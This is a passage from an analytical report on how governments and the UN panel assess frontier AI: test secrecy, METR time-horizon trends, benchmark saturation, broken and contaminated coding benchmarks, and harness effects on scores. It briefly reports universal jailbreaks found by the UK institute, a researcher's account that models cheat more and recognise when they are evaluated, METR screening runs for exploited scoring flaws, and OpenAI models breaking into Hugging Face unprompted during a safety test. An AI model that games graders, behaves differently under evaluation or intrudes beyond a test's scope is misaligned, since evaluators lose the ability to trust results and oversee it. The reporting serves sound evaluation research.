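Officials could also share a result through intelligence channels or in a phone call, so governments may have exchanged results that never became public. Countries outside the exchange wouldn't know about these results, and a UN scientist couldn't cite them.

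In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give their newest models to the UK institute until the US government had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*, citing Politico, quotes an American official as saying this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". Anthropic had already withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from the institute that month. The institute's director told a parliamentary committee that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access to the model. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release testing.

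The UK could lose its chance to test a model before release if it has to wait for the US review to finish. Suppose a company submits a model 30 days before release and the US review takes all 30 days. The UK would then start testing on release day. The UK institute's early plans allowed one to two weeks for its quickest automated round, including reporting, and several weeks for its most thorough tests, so its first findings would arrive after the public had the model. The wait need not always be that long, since the institute tested GPT-6 Astra before its release.

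### Why governments stay silent

Some test results would help attackers. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with weakened or missing safeguards. The UK institute has found universal jailbreaks, which defeat a model's safeguards across many kinds of harmful request, in every system it has tested. Publishing a jailbreak would let anyone use it before the developer could fix the flaw. The UK institute also maps how an AI capability could lead to real harm, which often requires sensitive information about likely attackers. It divides its staff into need-to-know groups and uses code names for companies and individual pre-release tests.

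As with companies, this is a better reason for hiding methods than for hiding conclusions. The UK institute published its 40-fold comparison without explaining how to break either model. An attacker would seem to gain even less from knowing whether a company had taken part in the American review.

Governments also depend on companies for access to models, which companies in both countries submit voluntarily. A company that disliked a published result could withhold its next model. This gives an institute a motive to publish cautiously, whether or not it has ever done so for that reason. The label "Model B" could reflect this motive or a wish not to direct attackers to the weaker product. Confidentiality can also improve safety, because a company that trusts the testers may show them more and fix what they find.

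Rivalry between states is another reason for secrecy. NIST says that CAISI's agreements help the government understand "the state of international AI competition". If the United States published everything it learned, competitors would know how large its lead was and which weaknesses its testers could detect. Early access to a model that finds software flaws can also help a government repair its own systems before others exploit them. An American official gave this as the reason for testing models before allies do. But the argument weakens once the repairs are finished, so it supports a delay better than permanent secrecy.

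Armed forces have the strongest reasons to say little, since an enemy who knew which AI systems they relied on could look for ways to deceive or disable those systems. Outsiders learned something about military plans from a dispute between Anthropic and the US government. Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government put the company on a national security blacklist, according to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). If Anthropic had quietly agreed, the public might never have known that such uses were under discussion.

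### What the UN Panel has to leave out

Resolution 79/325 restricts the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to "the non-military domain". The Panel's *Preliminary Report* therefore doesn't cover military applications or lethal autonomous weapons. The Panel also considers the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies outside its mandate where the military domain is concerned. Its members can study whether AI helps a terrorist group make a biological weapon, but not whether it helps a state's weapons programme.

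The Panel's mandate lets it assess non-state users but not states, though both can use the same model. Suppose a model can solve a difficult technical problem in weapons research. A novice might lack the equipment and practical skill to use the answer, while a state laboratory might have trained staff, money and materials and need only the answer. The model could therefore make more difference to the state laboratory, which the Panel has to ignore. The Panel lists the risk from non-state groups among the subjects on which it can't yet draw confident conclusions, so its account of biological risk is uncertain about those groups and omits states.

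Much the same probably applies to hacking. The Panel discusses criminals who use AI in cyberattacks, but a military unit using the same tool seems to fall outside its mandate. The exclusion may have been necessary for agreement, since the General Assembly created the Panel by consensus and few governments would invite foreign scientists to examine their weapons. But it prevents the Panel from studying several of the questions that government testers consider most urgent.

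### Testing AI for foreign policy

Governments have also begun to explore language models for analysis, planning and decision support in diplomacy and defence. Pozniak and Sania (2026), in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, argue that outsiders can't inspect how these systems were tested for such work. Whether a model suits a job depends on which documents it reads, who checks its answers, and what happens when it is wrong. For example, a ministry might use a model to look for signs that a crisis is escalating. An outsider would need to know about that task and see the test to judge whether the ministry had tested the model properly.

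Governments hesitate to reveal where they use AI because that could expose their diplomatic and security operations. Their suppliers have commercial and contractual reasons not to disclose failures. Pozniak and Sania conclude that "the most consequential deployments are the least visible". They also warn that several ministries, or several allies, may rely on the same family of models and so make the same mistake at the same time. Classification makes it hard to find out how common this is.

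To see how much public research exists, they screened nearly 80,000 records, mostly titles with abstracts, from 2018 to April 2026. They found 12 relevant evaluations, a small number for a use of AI with such serious consequences. Seven used games such as Diplomacy as a stand-in for foreign policy. The other five, which they count as direct evaluations, include wargame simulations. The share of relevant records, about 0.015%, isn't very meaningful because the collection included a lot of general AI research that nobody would expect to cover diplomacy.

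The search could have missed papers whose abstracts didn't mention the subject, and AI models did part of the sorting. Pozniak and Sania also acknowledge that governments and suppliers may run classified evaluations. Their evidence is much stronger support for the claim that outsiders can't see the testing than for the claim that governments don't test.

### What the United States and China can see of each other

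American officials can examine China's leading public models without asking anyone. In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model, which means anyone can download its weights. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* describes it as China's most advanced publicly available model. Kimi K3 beat the best American models on some tasks, such as building the visible part of websites, though Moonshot said it was weaker overall than Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

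A tester with a copy of the weights can train the model further and remove its safeguards. The UK institute considers this access essential for finding out what a model can do. American testers can therefore study Kimi K3 more thoroughly than a Chinese institute can study Fable 5, whose weights Anthropic keeps private. When a closed American model is available abroad, foreign testers can generally prompt it only with its safeguards on.

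Even that access can disappear. On 12 June 2026 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to suspend exports of its Mythos and Fable models to every country and all foreign nationals. Officials feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use them. In response, Anthropic took the models offline for everyone. Export-control experts doubted that the order was lawful, because customers use these models remotely and the regulations don't cover remote access.

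Chinese officials can still read what American companies publish, but not CAISI's unpublished results or the American testing framework. They also can't see which models American agencies use in secret, or what they use them for.

American knowledge of China has similar limits. Outsiders cannot learn from Kimi K3's weights what Moonshot is developing now or whether the Chinese military uses its models. Observers in Silicon Valley had assumed that China was far behind until the model's release showed otherwise, so they misjudged even a company that publishes its weights. American agencies may know more than they disclose. In 2025 the National Security Agency and the White House cyber office considered an advisory about threats from Chinese AI labs, but the administration dropped the idea, partly out of concern for innovation. It is also unclear from the American accounts what Chinese authorities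 test themselves and what each side learns through espionage.

This makes it risky to judge the race from public models alone. If each government assumes the other secretly has something better, both have a reason to hurry, even if neither has anything better. The dialogue on AI that the two countries agreed to in September 2026 could reduce the guesswork, but only if each shares information that the other can check.

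### Sharing results without publishing everything

Some secrecy makes testing safer. If governments had to publish every result in full, companies would probably submit fewer models, and testers might avoid the most dangerous experiments because attackers could obtain the findings. Assessors would then have more documents, but the evidence in them might be worse.

Governments could avoid much of this problem by sharing summaries of their tests in an agreed form. A government could tell others which model it had tested and when, whether the safeguards were on, which risks it had examined, and whether the result crossed a threshold the governments had set together. It could leave out the prompts, test questions and steps of any attack. Pozniak and Sania suggest similar methods for AI in foreign policy, including redacted documentation, invented scenarios that contain no classified data, and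 secure environments where approved outsiders can run tests.

The UK institute already has a procedure that could make such summaries more credible. Before it receives a model, it writes down its methods and the main kinds of claim it expects to make. If it also gave a sealed copy to a partner government, that partner could later check whether the testers had changed the plan to suit the result. The partner would still have to trust that the testers hadn't left out a whole set of tests.

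Even a one-line conclusion can be sensitive. If a government said that a certain model was exceptionally good at breaking into power grids, spies would know which weights to steal. Governments could share such findings in confidence, but countries without close security ties to London or Washington would probably learn nothing. The UN Panel would be in a particularly weak position because its members include nationals of China, Russia and Iran. The United States is unlikely to show them its classified results and more likely to give them a summary it would be willing to publish.

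## How fast an assessment goes out of date: the record of test scores

Even if companies and governments published everything they knew, an assessment of frontier AI would still describe systems from some months earlier. This matters more the faster the systems improve. The clearest record of that speed is METR's series of time horizons, which measure the length of the tasks that models can complete.

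### How far old evidence falls behind

Suppose a capability doubles every *D* months and an assessment's evidence is *L* months old. The capability has doubled *L*/*D* times since then, so

current level = reported level × 2^(*L*/*D*).

If the evidence is six months old and the capability doubles every four months, the true level is about 2.8 times the reported one. If doubling takes seven months, the factor is about 1.8. The table gives this factor for several ages of evidence and doubling times, including the shortest doubling time METR has estimated.

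| Age of the evidence | Doubling every 89 days | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 6 months | 4.1 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| 12 months | 17 | 8 | 3.3 |
| 14 months | 28 | 11 | 4 |

The formula works only for quantities that can keep doubling, such as time horizons, and not for percentage scores. It also doesn't measure danger. A model that handles tasks eight times as long isn't eight times as dangerous, because an attack may depend on one difficult step that the model either can or can't do. A model could gain that ability within a month, or improve for a year without gaining it.

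### Where the doubling times come from

The seven-month figure comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), in which Kwa and colleagues at METR estimated time horizons for models released since 2019. They added that growth might have sped up since 2024.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) supports that suspicion. In January METR enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 and re-estimated 14 models. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, or about six and a half months, which METR rounds to seven. It was 131 days when counting only models since 2023, with a confidence interval of 107 to 161, and 89 days when counting only those since 2024, for which METR gave no interval.

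Some of the speed came from changing the tasks. On the old set, the doubling time had been 165 days since 2023 and 109 days since 2024. The new tasks lowered the estimate for one version of GPT-4 from 8.5 minutes to 3.6 and raised the estimate for GPT-5 from 138 minutes to 214, though neither model had changed. Lower estimates for old models and higher ones for new models make the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks are an improvement but probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty.

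Nobody can be sure which doubling time to use for the coming year. The long series includes a slower period that may be over, and the short one covers few models. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by reward) takes up a sizeable share of developers' computing budgets. If it does, the recent rate would overstate how quickly the next assessment will go out of date.

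These are also mostly software tasks. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) reports similar time horizons for mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks where a model must operate a computer by looking at the screen. METR has found similar exponential growth in other domains, so the doubling time may apply outside software better than the time horizons themselves do.

### The February report against later results

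The 2026 Safety Report gave the best systems a 50% time horizon of just over two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page with a dated log of updates, lets readers compare that figure with what METR had measured by each date.

| Date | Event | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 6 August 2025 | METR adds GPT-5 | 2 h 18 min (old tasks) |
| 19 November 2025 | METR adds GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2 h 53 min (old tasks) |
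| End of November 2025 | Cut-off for the Safety Report's evidence | |
| 19 December 2025 | METR adds Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min (old tasks) |
| 29 January 2026 | METR changes the task set | GPT-5: 3 h 34 min; Opus 4.5: 5 h 20 min |
| 3 February 2026 | Safety Report comes out | "just over two hours" |
| 3 March 2026 | METR corrects a modelling mistake | Recent estimates fall by up to 20% |
| 8 May 2026 | METR adds Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 h (new tasks) |

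The Safety Report's figure matches the time horizon of GPT-5, which METR had measured almost four months before the cut-off. METR posted a higher estimate in November, but the error ranges of the two overlap so much that leaving it out made little difference. Leaving out Claude Opus 4.5 mattered more, because its time horizon on the same tasks was about twice GPT-5's. METR published that result on 19 December, too late to include, so the report was already behind by a factor of about two on the day it came out.

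By May the assessment was much further behind. In February, Bengio and colleagues had listed half-hour coding tasks, based on an 80% time horizon of around 25 minutes. METR's 80% time horizon for Anthropic's Mythos Preview was 3 hours 6 minutes, more than seven times as long. With a four-month doubling time, the formula predicts an increase of only about 2.5 times over the little more than five months from the end of November to 8 May.

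A fair comparison removes most of the difference. The evidence actually dated from August, so it was nine months old, which raises the predicted factor to 4.8. METR had also changed its task set, which raised GPT-5's 50% time horizon by 55%. If its 80% time horizon rose by the same proportion, the real growth was also about 4.8 times. The match is this close partly by luck, since METR's table doesn't include the new 80% figure for GPT-5, and the March correction shifted the estimates again. But an official who compared only 25 minutes with 186 would have concluded that progress was much faster than it probably was.

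### The UN Panel's figures from July

The UN Panel gave a growth rate for task length, a doubling every four to seven months. A rate should go out of date more slowly than a level, because it stays correct as long as growth is steady. But METR's estimate of a doubling every 89 days had been public for five months and is outside the Panel's range. The Panel may have been right to leave it out, because it covers such a short period and has no error range. At METR's rate, task length would grow 17-fold in a year, about twice the growth at the fast end of the Panel's range.

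The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI also wrote that, if the trend continued, agents would soon complete tasks that take programmers days or weeks. By METR's May estimate of sixteen hours, or two working days, this had partly happened already.

The best GPQA Diamond score that the Panel reported was around 95%. A better model could add at most about five points, so the figure will stay roughly right for years but will be almost useless for comparing newer systems.

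By mid-August, METR had added no model to its page since May, so the page had no newer estimate to check the Panel's range against. METR had run out of tasks that were long enough.

### Why METR distrusts values above 16 hours

METR fits a curve to a model's success rates on tasks of increasing length and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%. To estimate that length well, METR needs plenty of shorter and longer tasks, including many that the model fails.

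Very few tasks were long enough to test the limit of Mythos Preview's abilities. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which relays a report by the news site The Decoder, says only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. A model that solved two of those five would have a success rate of 40% on them, and one that solved three would have 60%, so a single task would determine whether a model appeared to be above or below 50%. The confidence interval for Mythos Preview ran from 8.5 to 55 hours, or from about one working day to seven.

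The lengths of the long tasks are uncertain too. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the others. If a task estimated at 20 hours really takes 12, a model that solves it gets too much credit.

With so few informative tasks, the statistical method matters more. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that the mistake METR corrected in March had inflated the 50% time horizons of recent models by up to 20%, but had affected older models less. METR had already called the enlarged task set nearly saturated in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), a month after the set's release.

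Some critics think the measurements were fragile well before this. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the leading models of 2025 had time horizons between one and four hours, a range with only 14 tasks. The topics of those tasks are public, so a developer could train a model on similar work and raise its time horizon, perhaps without meaning to. A reader replied that the overall trend also rests on six years of earlier results and on similar trends in other data. Both points seem right, because the trend is much better established than any one model's estimate. METR itself advises against caring whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

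If the next three models all reach the ceiling and get "at least 16 hours", a reader won't be able to tell whether progress has stopped or the tasks are too short. METR would need longer tasks, and someone would have to spend days on each one to time it.

### How long benchmarks last

Other tests go out of date in the same way. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026), Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues studied how often this happens. They collected benchmarks that appeared in at least five of 61 reports that major developers released between January 2022 and November 2025. They added some from widely cited papers and others, such as multilingual tests, to fill gaps. After removing benchmarks with unclear scoring or poor data, they had 60, all text-based.

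For each benchmark they took the gap between the best model's score and the fifth best. They divided it by its standard error, which indicates how much the gap would vary by chance with a different selection of questions. If the result is *R*, the saturation index is

*S* = exp(−*R*²).

The index is near 0 when the differences between the leading models are clear and near 1 when the models are too close to tell apart. Akhtar and colleagues count 0.7 and above as high, and 29 of the 60 benchmarks reached that level.

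That count depends heavily on a choice by Akhtar and colleagues, who calculate the standard error using the square root of the number of questions, rather than the number itself, to stop a few enormous benchmarks from distorting the results. On a benchmark of 400 questions where the best model scores 95% and the fifth best 91%, the usual formula gives a standard error of about 1.8 points. *R* is then 2.2 and the index is below 0.01, which means the benchmark is hardly saturated. With the square root, here 20, the standard error rises to about 8 points, *R* falls to 0.5, and the index becomes 0.78, which counts as high.

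They tested this choice by using the full number of questions instead. The benchmarks stayed in much the same order, but only 18% stayed in the same saturation category, out of five possible categories. The study is therefore good evidence of which benchmarks are more saturated than others, but much weaker evidence for the "nearly half" figure, which is the one most likely to reach an official.

Among benchmarks released within the previous 24 months, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old. The difference isn't statistically significant, although age was one of the most consistent predictors of saturation when Akhtar and colleagues considered several factors together. The figure for new benchmarks probably matters more to assessors, because it suggests that many tests stop separating the leading models within two years.

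Akhtar and colleagues also found that keeping the questions secret didn't prevent saturation, but only four of their 60 benchmarks were private, too few to rule out a benefit. Benchmarks with more questions were less saturated, partly because of the formula, in which more questions mean a smaller standard error. Benchmarks written by experts seemed less saturated than others of similar age.

Saturation can be good news, since it may mean models have mastered a task. But the index can also be high when the leading models are all stuck at the same low score, and a breakthrough may then make the benchmark useful again.

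The hardest tests have had quite different lifetimes. Scores on GPQA Diamond took about three years to approach the ceiling. METR's enlarged task set lasted 14 weeks, from its release on 29 January to the warning about 16 hours on 8 May.

Public tests of hacking skill may have gone out of date even faster. David Slater, a co-founder of the security company Armadin, said in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* that his company's agents beat every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. By the end of 2025 Armadin considered those benchmarks useless. Slater sells AI agents that attack customers' systems to find weaknesses, so he benefits if people believe they are that good. His staff had also given the agents extra training and human expertise. But others in the industry also wanted harder tests. Irregular, a laboratory that tests models for developers and governments,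 released one in late June 2026 that includes breaking into a restricted network.

### Testing time, cost and review

Testing also takes time. METR needs at least one to two weeks for a time-horizon evaluation. Its staff first get access to the model and choose a harness using a small set of practice tasks. They then run the model six times on each task in the main set. This should take about a day, but the software often breaks and they have to restart. Afterwards they look for runs in which the model exploited a flaw in the scoring, and several people check the suspicious ones.

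METR can't measure a time horizon for every model. Its page lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without one. A missing result therefore doesn't mean a model is unremarkable.

Testers who examine models before release may have less time than METR needs. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026) reports that some testers say they get days where they used to get weeks. Testers also often share a single connection to the model, with a usage limit. A developer could truthfully announce that outsiders had tested its model even if they had time for only a small part of their usual programme.

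Better tests cost more, too. Longer tasks use more computing power, and hacking tests need realistic targets. A client asked EquiStamp, a company run by Chris Canal, to build a harder version of a popular cyber benchmark using serious software flaws that nobody had published. Canal told Axios that one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and that he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Twenty flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million before anyone had run a test. The questions would also go out of date, because a flaw is no longer secret once someone publishes or repairs it.

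Review is the last stage of an assessment. The Safety Report was published two months after its evidence cut-off, which was a short time for a document with so many reviewers, whereas climate assessments take years.

The longest delay comes after publication, because officials keep using an annual report until the next one appears. If its evidence is two months old at publication, it is 14 months old when the next report replaces it. If the time horizon doubles every four months, the report understates it by a factor of 1.4 on its first day and 11 on its last. Cutting the review to one month would reduce the final factor only to about 9.5. Publishing every six months, with the same two-month review, would reduce it to 4.

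### Faster updates and their price

Both international bodies have tried to publish more often, and the UN Panel also plans to revise its main report during the year. The Safety Report's Key Updates and the Panel's thematic briefs are faster partly because they cover less. The two Key Updates concentrated on capabilities and safeguards, so a labour ministry had to wait until the next edition for a full account of what had changed about jobs. Someone also has to choose the subjects in advance, and new developments made the Panel's July list out of date within the month.

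Frequent updates also strain the reviewers. If nominees from 29 countries had to comment on a new draft every two months, many would probably stop reading closely or hand the work to someone junior. The team could drop the review for short updates, but then governments would have less reason to treat those updates as a shared account.

METR's page comes closest to continuous measurement, with results added on 15 dates between March 2025 and May 2026, or about once a month. No government reviews the results, and mistakes come to light after publication. A ministry that copied a figure in February might have found in March that it was 20% too high. The page also does not cover harms, safeguards or the economy.

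A reasonable compromise would be to separate the figures from the analysis. Governments could review the analysis once a year, while a small technical team kept a public table of scores. Each entry would need to list the model, the test date, the version of the task set and the success rate. With that information, a reader in May 2026 could have seen that the half-hour figure came from an August model and an older set of tasks.

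### Which findings last

Scores may matter less if governments use assessments mainly to learn about institutions, incentives and long-term trends, which should change more slowly. As a rough test, the table lists nine findings from the February 2026 Safety Report and how each had fared by early October.

| Finding in February 2026 | Kind of finding | State by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents reliably complete some half-hour coding tasks | Capability | Out of date by May |
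| The best systems succeed half the time on tasks of just over two hours | Capability | Out of date before publication |
| AI can't carry out multi-day projects independently | Capability | Doubtful for well-specified software tasks |
| No reports of AI conducting a real cyberattack from start to finish | Capability and events | Out of date in July |
| Task length doubles about every seven months | Trend | Growth continued, probably faster |
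| Tests before release are a poor guide to real behaviour | Measurement | Held |
| Developers know things about their systems that outsiders don't | Institutions | Held |
| Competition pushes companies to trade safety for speed | Incentives | Held |
| Risk management is mostly voluntary | Institutions | Partly out of date |

The record supports the claim fairly well. All four findings about what AI could do, or had done, were wrong or doubtful within eight months. The finding on cyberattacks no longer held after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face on their own during a safety test. The findings on measurement, secrecy and competition all held, and the accounts testers gave Axios support each of them. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said models were cheating more and learning to tell when they were being evaluated. He also said testers had to stay on good terms with companies,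 because companies give them access voluntarily.

Trends are less dependable. The report had the direction right, but METR published its faster estimates five days before it came out. Institutions can also change quickly when a law takes effect. Now that the EU can fine developers, "mostly voluntary" no longer describes the position of a company that sells there.

This is a small test, and choosing different findings might change the result. It also favours vague claims. "Competition pushes companies to trade safety for speed" could hardly have turned out false in eight months, whereas a time horizon of two hours could be wrong within weeks. A fairer comparison would need precise institutional findings, such as the number of days outside testers get before a release. Bengio and colleagues gave no such number in February, but the testers' accounts in July suggest that any number they gave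 might also have gone out of date.

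## Why test scores are hard to compare: studies of measurement

Even up-to-date test scores are hard to compare. To produce a score, evaluators choose the tasks, the harness, how much effort to put into elicitation, and how to mark the answers. Assessors then compare the score with a threshold and infer what the model could do outside the test. Each of these choices can change the conclusion, and researchers have measured some of the effects.

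### Whether a benchmark measures what its name says

Nobody can observe reasoning or safety directly, so a benchmark's designers pick tasks to stand in for them. A benchmark has construct validity if its scores support claims about the quality it is meant to measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences to see how well the designers had shown this. They started with 46,114 articles, used keywords and a language model to cut these to 522, and had 29 experts read the remaining articles.

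Only 53.4% of the articles gave any evidence of validity, and even a designer's own suggestion that the tasks reflected users' intentions could count. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Bean and colleagues give the example of questions from maths exams that forbid calculators. The examiners chose numbers that are easy to work with, so a high score wouldn't predict how a model performs on larger ones.

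Only 16.0% of the reviewed articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Suppose two models score 78% and 82% on a benchmark of 200 questions. Each score has a standard error of almost three points, so the gap could easily be due to chance, and most of the articles would give readers no way to tell. The review also has some uncertainty. When a second expert read 46 of the articles, the two readers agreed only moderately, and the collection stops at 2024.

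Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested validity by comparing how different benchmarks rank the same models. Two benchmarks that measure the same thing should put models in roughly the same order. The researchers ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, dropped eight of them that were saturated or too sensitive to answer format, and compared the rankings on the other 48.

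Capability benchmarks mostly ranked the models in similar orders. Their categories were hard to tell apart, because rankings on a reasoning benchmark often matched those on knowledge benchmarks as closely as those on other reasoning benchmarks. Rankings on safety benchmarks agreed much less. Many pairs of benchmarks labelled as tests of bias, refusal or the detection of unsafe content gave almost unrelated rankings, and some pairs ranked the models in partly opposite orders.

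Desai and colleagues point out that this doesn't prove the safety benchmarks are bad, because safety covers many different things. For instance, models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. A ministry that asks which model is safest will get a different answer depending on whether it tests for answering harmful requests or refusing harmless ones.

Some benchmarks, though, seem to measure something other than what their names suggest. In one question from BBQ, a test of social bias, a model is told that Maria and John often go to the gym together and is asked who is strong. The correct reply is that the question can't be answered. A biased model might pick John, but so might one that reasons poorly. Models' rankings by accuracy on BBQ were closer to their rankings on reasoning benchmarks than to those on other bias benchmarks. BBQ is often the only bias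 test that companies report for a new model, so when assessors see a higher score, it may reflect better reasoning and no change in bias.

The grading method also affects how models rank. Benchmarks that use another language model to grade answers tended to agree with each other, even when they covered different subjects. A shared answer format predicted agreement between two benchmarks better than a shared subject did.

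### Flawed questions in two coding benchmarks

A sensible choice of task doesn't help if the individual questions are faulty. The coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from the history of open-source Python projects. A model gets a description of a problem and the project's code, and it passes if its fix satisfies hidden tests. OpenAI built the benchmark in 2024 from 1,699 problems in an older version. Three experts checked each problem, and OpenAI kept the good ones.

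In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test of 500 problems. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 of the problems, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and the auditors found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138.

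In 35.5% of the audited problems, the hidden tests required details that the description didn't specify. For example, one set of tests requires a function name that the description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In a further 18.8%, the tests checked for features beyond those described. One set covers three bugs when the description mentions only one.

The 59.4% figure can't be generalized to the whole benchmark, because the auditors deliberately chose problems that a model had trouble with. They found 82 flawed problems, about 16% of the 500. If the other 418 are all sound, a model that solved every sound problem and no flawed one would score about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so the benchmark could measure little further legitimate progress.

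OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks, but within a few months it audited that benchmark too and withdrew the recommendation. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents supervised by a researcher reviewed those 286 and judged 200 of them broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In a second review of the same tasks, human engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so more tasks may be broken.

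The best score on SWE-bench Pro had meanwhile risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The higher score represents about 587 tasks, but the engineers counted only 482 sound tasks, so the best model must have passed at least 105 that they considered broken. This was partly because some tests were too weak and let incomplete fixes through. Weak tests raise scores and overly strict tests lower them, so an assessor can't correct for a faulty benchmark by adding a few points.

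OpenAI competes on these benchmarks, so it gains if people distrust a test on which its rivals do well. But it had built one of the two and endorsed the other, so the audits also embarrassed it. The ranking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

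### How testers detect contamination

The problems and solutions in SWE-bench Verified come from public projects. Many developers train models on those projects, which makes contamination likely.

The first clue was that GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible to solve from the description alone. In one case, the hidden tests required a particular setting that the description didn't clearly ask for. The model mentioned the setting in its written reasoning, along with roughly which version of the software had introduced it. This information could have come from the release notes.

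Those 31 problems are worth 6.2 percentage points on the 500-problem benchmark. In the six months before the audit, the best score had risen by 6.0 points. Contamination in one model could therefore be as large as the progress people were using the benchmark to track, though this doesn't mean that memorization explains the whole rise.

OpenAI then looked for contamination more systematically. It had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every problem in the benchmark. GPT-5 had the correct solutions and up to 15 turns to get details from each model. Another model graded how much each answer revealed, and a further check on the strongest cases made sure that GPT-5 hadn't revealed the solution itself. All three models could reproduce details of some problems or solutions. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini gave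 a task description and its solution from only the problem's identification number.

This method can prove that a model has seen a problem but can't rule it out, because a model that fails to recite a solution might still solve the problem more easily for having seen it. The method also doesn't produce a corrected score. Testers need new, unpublished problems of the same difficulty to get one.

### One model, two harnesses

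On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI benchmarks, published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple turn-based games. The games come without instructions, so a model has to work out both the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the same model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another on the same set of games.

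The difference was mainly in what the model could retain between moves. With the Standard harness, Astra kept only the notes it wrote. With the Provider Adapter harness, it also kept its private reasoning, and the software condensed the conversation when it became too long.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published in July, explains how a test's set-up can affect a model's score. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, lost its reasoning after every move and had to work the game out afresh. It also lost the oldest moves once the record of play passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI's researchers let Sol keep its reasoning and condensed the record instead of cutting it, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in a set-up that suits its own models, but ARC Prize's tests of Astra also suggest that the set-up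 affects scores.

The harness also changed how much elicitation mattered. ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much reasoning the model does before it answers.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
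| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

This setting moved the score by 45 points with the Standard harness and by about three with the Provider Adapter. The two headline figures come from different levels of effort, 62.7% from the maximum and 99.9% from "high", so the gap between them doesn't isolate the effect of the harness. The harness accounts for 36 points at maximum effort and 45 at "high".

The two scores are useful for different questions. If a government wants to know what a customer could do with Astra, the Provider Adapter is the better guide, because OpenAI uses the same memory features in its own products. If it wants to compare models from several companies, the Standard harness is better because it tests them all the same way. Comparing one model's Provider Adapter score with another's Standard score is misleading. OpenAI cited only the 99.9% Provider Adapter score in its launch announcement,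 and news outlets set it beside the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored with the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out this mismatch and acknowledges that TNW's own launch coverage made the same comparison. With the Standard harness for both models, the score rose from 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 62.7% for Astra, which is still a large improvement but well short of the maximum.

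The human baseline is also ambiguous. A model's score depends on how many moves it needs compared with people. ARC Prize sets the baseline for each level at the median number of moves among the people who finished it, which leaves out everyone who got stuck. It also reports that humans can solve every game, but OpenAI estimates from the records of play that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games. A model that scores 60% could therefore be above or below "human level", depending on which humans it is compared with.

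Differences in prompting can have similar effects. Desai and colleagues, who gave models no worked examples, compared some of their rankings with those of HELM, an earlier large study that showed models examples before each question. On ten benchmarks the rankings agreed well, with an average correlation of 0.74, where 1 means the same order. On four benchmarks that required free-form answers in an exact format, the correlation was only 0.25. Rankings that change with the prompt are a poor basis for policy, though these figures are rough because the two studies had only three models in common.

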